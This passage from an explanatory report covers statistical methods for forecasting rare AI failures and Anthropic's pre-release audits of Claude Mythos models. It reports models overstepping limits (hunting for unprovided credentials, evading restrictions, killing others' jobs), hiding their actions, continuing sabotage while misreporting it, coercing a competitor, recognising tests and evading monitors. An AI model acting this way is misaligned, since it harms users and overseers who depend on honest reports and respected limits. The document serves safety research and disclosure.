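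Rates varied greatly even between similar environments. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the rule in 89 per cent of runs in one version of an email-assistant scenario and in none of 1,448 runs in another. GPT-5 committed no violations in ten environments and broke the rule in 30 per cent of runs in the eleventh, where some failures may have been confusion about the task. Its overall rate was 9 per cent because the researchers ran the eleventh environment far more often than most of the others. If every environment counted equally, the figure would be under 3 per cent. A company that wanted to weight such rates by exposure would have to define its situations narrowly, since the rate for "an email assistant under pressure" depends heavily on the version of the scenario.

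Knowing the effect of each feature could help predict behaviour in untested situations, but only up to a point. In a smaller check on selected models and environments, the researchers added environment-specific details to the 12 features, and the formula still captured only about half of what was predictable about the models' behaviour. The formula also assumes that each feature multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the others are, so it would not capture the effect of a deadline that matters only when the permitted tool is broken.

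Tuning the scenarios could also bias comparisons between their features. If a tester adjusts a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees fewer violations, the drop may have had nothing to do with the threat. The tester has selected wording that happened to work in one exact version, and almost any change would make it work less well. To reduce this bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. This makes their comparisons more trustworthy, but it doesn't make the environments more like ordinary use.

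Adding an incentive can also make a scenario look more like a test. In the Claude 4.5 models, conflicts between goals raised the odds that a model would write that it might be in an evaluation by up to about a factor of two. The estimated effect of a conflict may therefore include the effect of recognising a test. Recognising a test could make a model behave better or lead it to play along with a dramatic story, and Lynch and colleagues' results don't show which is more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible evaluation and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. With only 20 runs, this difference is too small to mean much.

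## The statistics of failures too rare to appear in a test

Forecasting harm from the violation rates in pressure tests requires combining those rates with exposure and with severity, the amount of harm a failure does. But the failures that contribute most to the forecast may be too rare to appear in any test a developer can afford.

### Expected harm

The expected harm from a model over some period is a sum over the kinds of situation it meets:

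Expected harm = Σ (exposure × conditional failure rate × severity)

In an invented example, an old model fails in one session in 1,000, and each failure takes an hour to repair. Its successor fails in one session in 10,000. But the successor is more skilled and people trust it with more access, so its average failure takes 50 hours to repair.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
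| Failures | 1,000 | 100 |
| Average harm per failure | 1 hour | 50 hours |
| Total harm | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours |

Failures fall tenfold, but total harm rises fivefold because the average failure is 50 times as harmful. The new model does more harm overall whenever its average failure is more than ten times as harmful as the old one's, so a rough estimate of severity may be enough.

The total may also not show where the harm comes from. Suppose 990,000 of the new model's sessions are short and contain 50 failures that waste an hour each. The other 10,000 are long sessions with broad access, and they contain 50 failures that waste 99 hours each. The totals are still 100 failures and 5,000 hours, but one per cent of the sessions accounts for 99 per cent of the harm. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would include only about 100 of the long ones and would have a 61 per cent chance of containing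 none of the 99-hour failures. If the tester ran 10,000 long sessions instead, she could expect to see about 50 of them.

An average score is even less sensitive to rare failures than a failure count is. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 transcripts from 1 to 10, where 10 is best, and one transcript drops from 10 to 1. The mean falls by 0.009. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the mean is about 0.032, so the drop is well within the noise. Nine transcripts that each lose a point for an unnecessary disclaimer would lower the mean by the same amount.

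With a larger sample, a developer could detect a shift of 0.009 but still couldn't tell from the mean whether a few disasters or many small lapses had caused it. The scale also has a floor, so an agent that deletes one file without permission and an agent that destroys a company's backups might both get a 1.

### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails at rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

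(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is therefore about 3 in 10,000. Over ten million sessions, that rate would produce 3,000 failures. At 50 hours of harm per failure for the new model, the total would be 150,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the bound down to one in a million, a tester would need three million trials without a failure. A single failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

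Engineers of safety-critical software faced this difficulty decades ago, when some systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that this requirement prompted their best-known paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued there that such requirements often lie near or beyond the state of the art, and that the obstacle is more often showing that software meets them than building it. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

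A Bayesian calculation is hardly more reassuring. Suppose someone initially considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n clean trials, she should estimate a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half, that the next n will also be clean. After 10,000 clean trials, she should estimate a probability of about 1 in 1,000 that the next ten million sessions will all be clean. Someone with good reason to expect a very low failure rate could be more optimistic, but most of that optimism would come from her prior reasons, not the test.

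AI developers can gather evidence about rare failures faster than aircraft engineers can, because people can use a popular model for millions of sessions within days. But developers get this evidence only after release, and they have to start again with each new version.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with records of past conversations can at least make the test large and realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. A grading model then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way and compared the forecast rates of misbehaviour with the rates it found after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

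The worst error was much larger. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that with a perfect simulation the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

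The simulation came closer than the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor for 11 of the 20 categories, but its overall score was no better. Its advantage was clearer among the categories whose rates changed by at least half, where it came closer for eight of 11. A developer mainly needs a forecast for those categories, so the method is more useful than the overall comparison suggests.

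It doesn't solve the problem of very rare failures, though. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could deliberately oversample conversations where failures are more likely and then correct for the oversampling.

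### Extrapolating to the worst queries

A test without failures is more informative if the tester also measures how close each query came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to a particular query shows the behaviour. A model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, but most testers would sample one answer, see a refusal and record a pass.

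Jones and colleagues then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For the highest scores, the theory predicts a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of probabilities, the line becomes a power law:

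−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, and the fitted line determines C and k.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 would elicit a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. A tester could make this forecast without having seen any harmful answers.

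Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time.

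Across all the test sizes, that figure was 72 per cent, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Its errors were more often overestimates, which are better than underestimates in a safety forecast.

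They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, and measured how likely each was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. This is a good result, but multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

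A model can also be risky when each individual query is unlikely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86 per cent. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data, so a developer who fixed only the worst queries could leave much of the risk in place.

The largest extrapolations in these experiments covered about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would require six. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend that far, but they could not check, and the relationship may depart from a line fitted to ten points outside the range they tested.

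### Making rare answers common

Measuring an elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many samples when the behaviour is rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

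To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version that complies more readily, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it:

Estimated probability = average of (h × p/q)

A tester can estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from an unsafe version of it. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, harmless answers count as zero, and the estimate is the average over all samples. Suppose 200 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and the unsafe version was 4,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. The estimate is 200/500 × 1/4,000, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the tester would have had a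 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answer. In the experiments, this method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

In the same study, Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen 2.5 7B's chance of a harmful answer rose from 2 in 10,000 to 45 per cent with the riskiest paraphrase. A very low probability for one wording is therefore poor evidence of how safely a model handles the topic.

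Angell and colleagues also used 30 per cent of the paraphrases to forecast the worst-case risk among the other 70 per cent, with good results. But because they split the paraphrases at random, versions of the same request could appear in both groups. Real users will ask about things that no test request covered, which makes forecasting harder.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* also starts from a less safe version of the model. The method blends that version's word probabilities with the original's in different proportions, measures how often the blends comply at proportions where compliance is common, and extends the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, this needed 30 times fewer samples than direct testing. Both methods need access to the model's internals or word probabilities, so an outside auditor usually can't apply them to a commercial model without the developer's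 help.

To find dangerous prompts, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains AI agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) explains that an agent searching for a very rare behaviour almost never succeeds, so it gets little feedback to learn from. Transluce therefore samples from a separate proposal model that shows the behaviour more often and calculates a lower bound on how strongly the original model tends towards it. The lab calls this the propensity bound.

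The importance-sampling weights p/q give a bound of this kind, because the average of their logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of their average. Suppose every answer from the proposal model shows the behaviour, half with a weight of 1/100 and half with a weight of 1/10,000. The estimated probability is the average weight, about 1 in 200. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1 in 1,000. This second figure is too low, but it is steadier and improves gradually as a prompt gets better, so the searching agent has something to learn from before it has produced a single failure.

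According to *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's profile of Transluce, the lab's agents found ordinary-seeming prompts that led open models to encourage self-harm. Although a high propensity bound can prove that a prompt is dangerous, a low one doesn't prove it safe, because the proposal model may have missed harmful answers. Schwettmann points out that the search also doesn't show how likely such situations are in real use.

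In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) try to narrow that gap by searching for categories of query instead of exact prompts. One category was requests for a list of prison survival tools with short descriptions, and GPT-4.1 Mini often responded to these by recommending illegal weapons. Many people could independently write a query in that category, so a developer could estimate its exposure by counting such queries in its records. Rahn and colleagues note that a common category with a low failure rate can produce as many violations in use as a rare one with a high rate. However, their search looks for the worst responses, so it would tend to find the rare categories with high failure rates.

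Most of these methods count a response as either harmful or harmless. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability that a response's severity exceeds a chosen threshold. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates variations on them and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and after three rounds a fifth of the prompts produce responses above the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000.

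The method needs only a model's responses, and Eshra and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, sometimes with as few as 200 queries. They measured excessively long answers and, for the open models, endless repetition. A program can score both, but scoring the severity of a lie or a stolen key takes judgement. They built their prompts from randomly selected word fragments, and they warn that the resulting probabilities are for comparing models, not for estimating how often something happens in use.

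### When the assumptions fail

All the forecasts above assume that future use will resemble the sample. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often changed more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. People also give more capable models different work, as in the coding-agent example, so records from a predecessor can understate how often a new model will face tempting situations. And people who want to misuse a model change their requests in response to what works.

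The rule of three also depends on the trials being independent, and repeated runs of the same scenario usually aren't. In Järviniemi and colleagues' email-assistant scenario, for example, more runs of the version in which Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke the rule would have revealed nothing about the version in which it usually did. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

Effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

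Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If a tester runs 50 scenarios 200 times each and ρ is 0.1, her 10,000 runs provide about as much information as 480 independent ones. If she sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 0.6 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. If the scenario completely determines the outcome, she effectively has 50 trials and a bound of about 6 per cent. A tester with 10,000 runs will usually learn more about rare failures by using 10,000 different scenarios than by repeating 50.

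Failures in use can cluster too. A model that averages 100 failures a month might have none for 11 months and 1,200 in the twelfth, when a software update breaks a permitted tool for every customer. Anyone who looked only at the first 11 months would think the model safer than it is, and the company may not have enough people to handle 1,200 failures at once.

Severity is the least certain of the three quantities in the formula. Testers can count failures in a simulation, but they have to imagine how much harm each would have done in reality, and for failures that have never happened, they may have no record to consult. A company can still calculate the severity at which its decision would change, such as the factor of ten in the first example, and ask whether the true figure could plausibly be on the other side of it. If it could, the company knows that its decision depends on a figure it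 can't yet estimate well.

### Losses that an average misrepresents

A correct formula can give an unusable answer when the average loss depends almost entirely on the most extreme losses. Suppose the chance that a failure causes a loss of more than x hours is 1/√x. Half of all failures then cause a loss of less than four hours. If no loss can exceed a million hours, the average is about 2,000 hours. If the limit is a billion, the average is about 63,000, and with no limit it is infinite.

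A record of 100 past failures would hardly help to choose between these figures, because it would have a 90 per cent chance of containing none that caused a loss of a million hours or more. The average loss in that record would probably be far below the true average. It would be better to report the probability of exceeding each of several levels of harm, with its uncertainty, and to say beyond what level there is no evidence.

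Irreversible losses raise a different objection to comparing models by expected harm. A model that causes a thousand one-hour failures has the same expected harm as a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a million-hour loss. A large company that can insure against the loss might reasonably treat the two alike. But if the loss is a death or the destruction of irreplaceable records, no amount of time saved elsewhere undoes it. Small risks of this kind also add up. If each of 50 releases has a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one is about 40 per cent.

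A separate limit on the probability of irreversible harm therefore makes sense, so that ordinary benefits can't offset it. The limit can't be zero, because no useful system would meet it, and if it is very low, nobody can run enough failure-free trials to show that a model complies. Developers and their customers can often do more about the severity of a failure than about its probability. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it through that connection, however it behaves, and engineers can check its permissions directly without waiting for a failure that may occur once in ten million sessions. They still have to check whether the agent could obtain other credentials.

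## Pre-release audits and monitored use: the Claude Mythos Preview assessment

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before its rarest failures have had much chance to occur. Anthropic bases this decision on several kinds of evidence. The broadest is an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model takes the model being tested through many scenarios and a judge model scores the tested model's conduct. In April 2026 Anthropic published excellent audit results for Claude Mythos Preview, but also reported that earlier versions of the model had seriously misbehaved in ways its tests had missed.

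### How an audit produces a score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing report that accompanied the model, describes the procedure, which starts with about 1,150 short scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. The scenarios include requests for help with harmful projects, opportunities to misbehave unprompted, routine work, and odd situations that might bring out surprising behaviour.

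An investigator model takes one description and builds the scenario around the model under test, called the target. It writes the target's instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target uses. It can insert replies that the target never wrote, to test whether the target will continue from them. It can also rewind a conversation and try another approach, so one investigation may contain dozens of conversations. A judge model then reads the record and scores the target from 1 to 10 on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user or refusing harmless requests.

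The overall score, "misaligned behaviour", is one of these dimensions, not an average of the others. It is a catch-all for cooperation with misuse and for harmful actions that the target takes on its own initiative. The judge scores each investigation on it, and Anthropic averages the scores over about 2,300 investigations.

Two models served as both investigator and judge in this audit, and each investigated every scenario. One was a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced safeguards, and the other was Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic saw no sign that Mythos Preview was lenient when judging itself. There was no metric on which Mythos Preview did significantly worse than an older model with one investigator and significantly better with the other.

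The judge scores nearly every investigation on every dimension, relevant or not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, mentions conversations about personal finance that the judge scores for harmful sexual content. This makes the absolute numbers hard to interpret. Suppose that only 1 per cent of scenarios give a model any chance to help someone make explosives. A model that scores 10, the worst score, in all of those and 1 everywhere else will average 1.09, compared with 1.00 for a model that never helps. Anthropic therefore considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

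Anthropic keeps most of its scenarios private to keep them out of future models' training data. Outsiders can use Petri, an open-source tool that runs a similar audit with a smaller, public set of scenarios. Anthropic used Petri to compare an early version of Mythos Preview with other companies' models, running 362 investigations per model. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted as investigators, and the scores were averaged across three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on the safety measures. Using judges from three companies reduces concern about favouritism, but Petri simulates every user and tool, so its results show less about how a model behaves on a real computer. Anthropic had recently added scenarios with real tools on isolated machines to its own audit.

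### The best-behaved model and the riskiest

In the main audit, deception-related behaviours and successful misuse attempts both fell by more than half compared with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also did well in a simulated test that put it under pressure to misbehave by giving it a difficult, urgent task with nobody available to advise it. It took destructive actions in 0.3 per cent of cases and gave up too easily, or was otherwise ineffective, in another 0.5 per cent. Anthropic said that, "on essentially every dimension we can measure", Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released.

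The company also thought that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It explained this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put her clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to the most remote and dangerous places.

Anthropic gave three reasons why the same could be true of a more capable model. It can do more harm when it acts wrongly, especially if it is as good at cybersecurity as Mythos Preview. It often uses complex tools in ways that an average user would not expect, which makes its work harder to check casually. And because it is usually reliable, people give it more freedom and supervise it less. Expected harm can rise because more skill makes failures more severe, more freedom creates more opportunities for them, and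 weaker supervision makes it less likely that anyone will stop them early.

The comparison explains well how both descriptions can be true, but the extra risk is not inevitable, because developers and users choose how much freedom to give a model. Anthropic urged the organisations with access to Mythos Preview not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

Anthropic's employees had been using early versions widely since 24 February 2026, and the company recorded a few dozen significant incidents. Nearly all, including all the most severe, involved versions before the final one. The model had generally gone too far in trying to complete a difficult task for a user. It searched for access keys that nobody had given it, worked around restrictions, published internal material and shut down other people's running jobs. In rare cases it then tried to hide what it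 had done.

Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. None were by the final version. These figures are reassuring, but monitoring is most likely to miss the cover-ups that succeed. Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher in other kinds of use, where hiding something is a more obvious option.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was pursuing its users' tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal of its own. Even so, the incidents were not necessarily innocent mistakes. When researchers examined the model's internal activity during some of them, they found patterns associated with rule-breaking and concealment, even where its written reasoning showed no clear sign of either.

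The company attributes the rise in incidents mainly to wider use and partly to somewhat worse behaviour in the early versions. This explanation fits the guide comparison, but an outsider would need the numbers of incidents and comparable sessions for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 to check it.

### Why the tests missed the worst behaviour

Before giving employees wide access to the model, Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review. A small group ran about a dozen quick assessments, including a large automated audit, attempts to get the model to steal closely guarded company data, and a replay of a week of real coding requests. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead with the release to employees. They noticed some warning signs, such as a tendency to claim to have completed steps it hadn't. But Anthropic found the most concerning behaviours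 only later, while monitoring the model in everyday use.

One reason was that the incidents happened in long sessions of work on a computer connected to a network. An investigator model can convincingly play a user for a few messages, but it struggles to simulate hours of such work, where every file and error message has to be consistent with what came before.

Another reason was that cover-ups were rare. Suppose that an audit was a random sample of coding sessions, that each of its 2,300 investigations contained 30 conversations, and that the model covered something up in one conversation in a million. The audit would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including a cover-up. Audit scenarios are more tempting than an average session, but this improves the odds only if they include the particular temptation that leads to a cover-up.

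The review's design also limited what it could find. Restricting access to a small group protected the company's systems but reduced the variety of tasks the model encountered. Testers had only a day, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures.

In about 0.05 per cent of training episodes, the model had already tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would give it a shortcut, and it had succeeded in about 0.01 per cent of episodes. Anthropic could find such rare events because it had reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts, but it couldn't tell whether this behaviour would carry over to real work.

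Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes sloppiness and overselling by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It suggests that these problems are more common and more visible in the researcher's own work because that work often involves very difficult tasks, long runs and results that are hard to check. This is one person's experience with older models, but it is another reason to look at long, difficult work, since an average over short scenarios would give such problems little weight.

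*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that testing before deployment is still necessary but cannot be the main means of control. Anthropic's account supports this, since monitoring found what the review had missed. However, such monitoring detects a failure after it has happened, which is of limited use if the harm is irreversible. Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, with rehearsals beforehand and more tests inside the software its agents actually use.

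### Conditions in which Mythos Preview did worse

A model can do best on average and still do worse than its predecessors in particular circumstances. The clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested early versions of Mythos Preview as a research agent inside an AI company. The institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model could secretly undermine the research it was doing. None of the four models tested did so unprompted.

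The institute then gave the models records of work in which sabotage had already begun. Another model had generated these records, and the researchers cut them off at various points to see whether the model under test would continue the sabotage or correct it.

| Model | Began sabotage unprompted | Continued sabotage already begun | Share of continued cases in which reasoning and output did not match |
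|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 0% | Not applicable |

A mismatch means, for example, that the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the two older models, and was far more likely to be misleading when it did. An even earlier version continued sabotage in 12 per cent of cases, so training seems to have reduced this behaviour.

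The 7 per cent is a conditional rate, so its importance depends on how often a model is in the middle of sabotage it didn't start. That may be very rare, since none of the models started any sabotage themselves. But UK AISI points out that when several models work together, one could take over a task that another had already begun to sabotage.

Mythos Preview also behaved worse when competing. Andon Labs, an outside testing company, had an early version run a simulated vending-machine business against Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs told the models to maximise profit relative to the others and said that all but the most profitable agents would be shut down after a year. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was substantially more aggressive than its rivals. It made one competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off to dictate the competitor's prices. It also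 knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that it hadn't been charged for. The instructions encouraged ruthlessness, but the other two models did neither of these things under the same instructions.

A model can even fail every time in a narrow situation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, describes computer tasks that began at a login screen but supplied no password. Every Claude model in the comparison tried to guess or find login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 took more drastic measures in about 20 per cent of its runs. Some training tasks had accidentally rewarded guessing. The test results are compatible with the very low rate of workarounds in monitored use, since an agent may seldom encounter a login screen without having a password.

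Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at dealing with sabotage already under way, so the ranking of the two models depends on how much weight that condition gets. It should get very little for most users, but much more for a company that lets several agents take over one another's research.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness may also make audit results too favourable. Anthropic looked for signs of it that never appear in a model's text, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short plain-language descriptions. Researchers first removed transcripts in which the scenario openly mentioned a test. They then applied the tool to the model's activity just before each reply and checked whether the description referred to an evaluation.

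Anthropic's summary reports hidden signs of test awareness in about 29 per cent of transcripts, and Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* repeats that figure. The rate depends on the unit counted. Signs of awareness appeared in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, with another 9.4 per cent unclear. Hidden signs appeared in about 29 per cent of separate conversations and in more than half of complete investigations, though the last figure is partly inflated because some investigations ended with open discussion of the test. In 465 transcripts of real coding work, the same method found hidden signs in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3 per cent, so the model rarely mistook ordinary work for a test.

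These figures don't show whether awareness changed the model's behaviour. To find out, researchers took an early version of the model, weakened the internal patterns associated with recognising tests, and repeated the audit. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly through cooperation with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly and never scored above 4 out of 10.

Even with those patterns weakened, Mythos Preview scored better than unaltered versions of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which kept any advantage that recognising a test might give them. Test awareness is therefore unlikely to explain its lead over the older models. The experiment is weaker evidence of how Mythos Preview would behave if it did not suspect a test at all, because the researchers reduced its awareness without eliminating it.

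Anthropic found that a later model, Mythos 5, mentioned testing about as often as Opus 4.8 and somewhat more often than other recent models. Weakening the model's awareness of being tested did not change its behaviour dramatically. Different ways of measuring awareness gave inconsistent results, which Anthropic attributes partly to noise and partly to the term "awareness" covering several things.

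A related habit is reasoning about how a grader will mark an answer. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found such written reasoning in most long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. By the end of that stage, the rate in alignment-related training tasks was about 5 per cent. This lower rate is more worrying for an audit, because a model that reasons about how an alignment grader will mark it may learn to satisfy the grader without adopting the conduct it is meant to reward.

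The possibility of concealed motives matters most for Anthropic's strongest conclusion. According to Redwood Research, the company's risk report concluded that Mythos Preview has no unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk, and argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. One possible supporting argument is that Mythos Preview is continuous with older models, and that if Opus 4.6 had had such inclinations and acted on them, someone would have noticed. *claude mythos the system card*, a review on LessWrong, objects to this kind of argument, especially for Mythos Preview.

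The objection is good because a large jump in capability makes an older model's record less informative. In its own 24-hour review, Anthropic found that the early version was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing. Redwood Research also suggests that current assessments aren't critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, an error in April would have done little harm, but the same error could do much more with a stronger model.

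### Building tests from real sessions

One response to evaluation awareness is to build tests from real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation, described in the previous section, has a new model rewrite the last reply in real conversations. Real users wrote the prompts, so the conversations are less likely to contain the implausible details that reveal a scenario is invented.

Agents are harder to test this way than conversations. A conversation test can stop at the reply, but an agent's action changes the files and messages it sees next, so the tester has to recreate its surroundings. Anthropic avoided this problem by testing only one action at a time. Researchers found internal coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each record just before the destructive action and had both models choose what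 to do next.

Mythos Preview acted destructively less often than Opus 4.6 whichever model's sessions the researchers replayed, but the size of the difference depended heavily on whose sessions they used. Both models chose a destructive action less than half the time, even though every session had originally included one. Replaying each session only once would therefore miss many of the failures these sessions could produce.

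Choosing sessions because an older model misbehaved in them also biases the test. A new model that never deletes files but publishes confidential ones would do well on a test built from sessions in which the older model deleted files. For the audit of Mythos 5, Anthropic reduced this bias by adding 86 scenarios from real sessions that offered good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work, whether or not any model had taken them.

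Tests built from real material can still be unrealistic. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview was 78 per cent accurate at telling records of real use from recreations of the same tasks in testing software. The institute had asked it to make the distinction, so the result doesn't show that it would do so unprompted, but the recreations did differ from real use in some way it could detect. Realism is also not enough on its own, since the 24-hour review replayed a week of real requests and still missed the worst behaviour.

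### The score since April

Later Claude models have not improved steadily on the audit. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model to date by this measure, ahead of Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, was slightly worse than Opus 5.

| Model | Scenario descriptions | Investigations | Overall misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 1,150 | About 2,300 | Better than all earlier Claude models |
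| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 1,450 | About 2,900 | Slightly worse than Mythos Preview, similar to Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | About 2,100 | About 4,100 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 |

Between these releases, the audit nearly doubled in size and Anthropic replaced the investigators and judges with newer models, so scores are comparable within one report but not between reports. The choice of judge could become more important, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, the first model to do so since Opus 4.7. This did not affect the September audit's results, because Mythos 5 was the judge.

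The overall score also combines changes in opposite directions. Compared with Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 cooperated more with misuse and more readily accepted users' claims that they had permission for something harmful. But it was less likely to ignore explicit restrictions, invent information it had supposedly received, or claim to have finished work that it hadn't. A company with trustworthy employees might prefer Mythos 5.1, while one offering a model to the public might prefer Opus 5.

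Safeguards outside the model can also affect the score. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with extra filters for general release. When a filter detects a risky request, an older model answers instead. Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse on the audit because the older models agreed to some requests that the newer one would have refused. The older models are also less able to give dangerous help, so the worse score does not necessarily mean the product is more dangerous.

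By September, Anthropic was also listing the audit's likely blind spots, including very long sessions, work involving several agents, languages other than English, and tasks that are impossible without breaking out of a restricted environment. Before publishing, the company had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the assessment with internal discussions. This review found that the list omitted the audit's thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of investigations could characterise behaviours that rare, which it called an inherent limit of behavioural testing. The review led Anthropic to acknowledge an important limitation, though a review by the company's own model does not replace an independent one.

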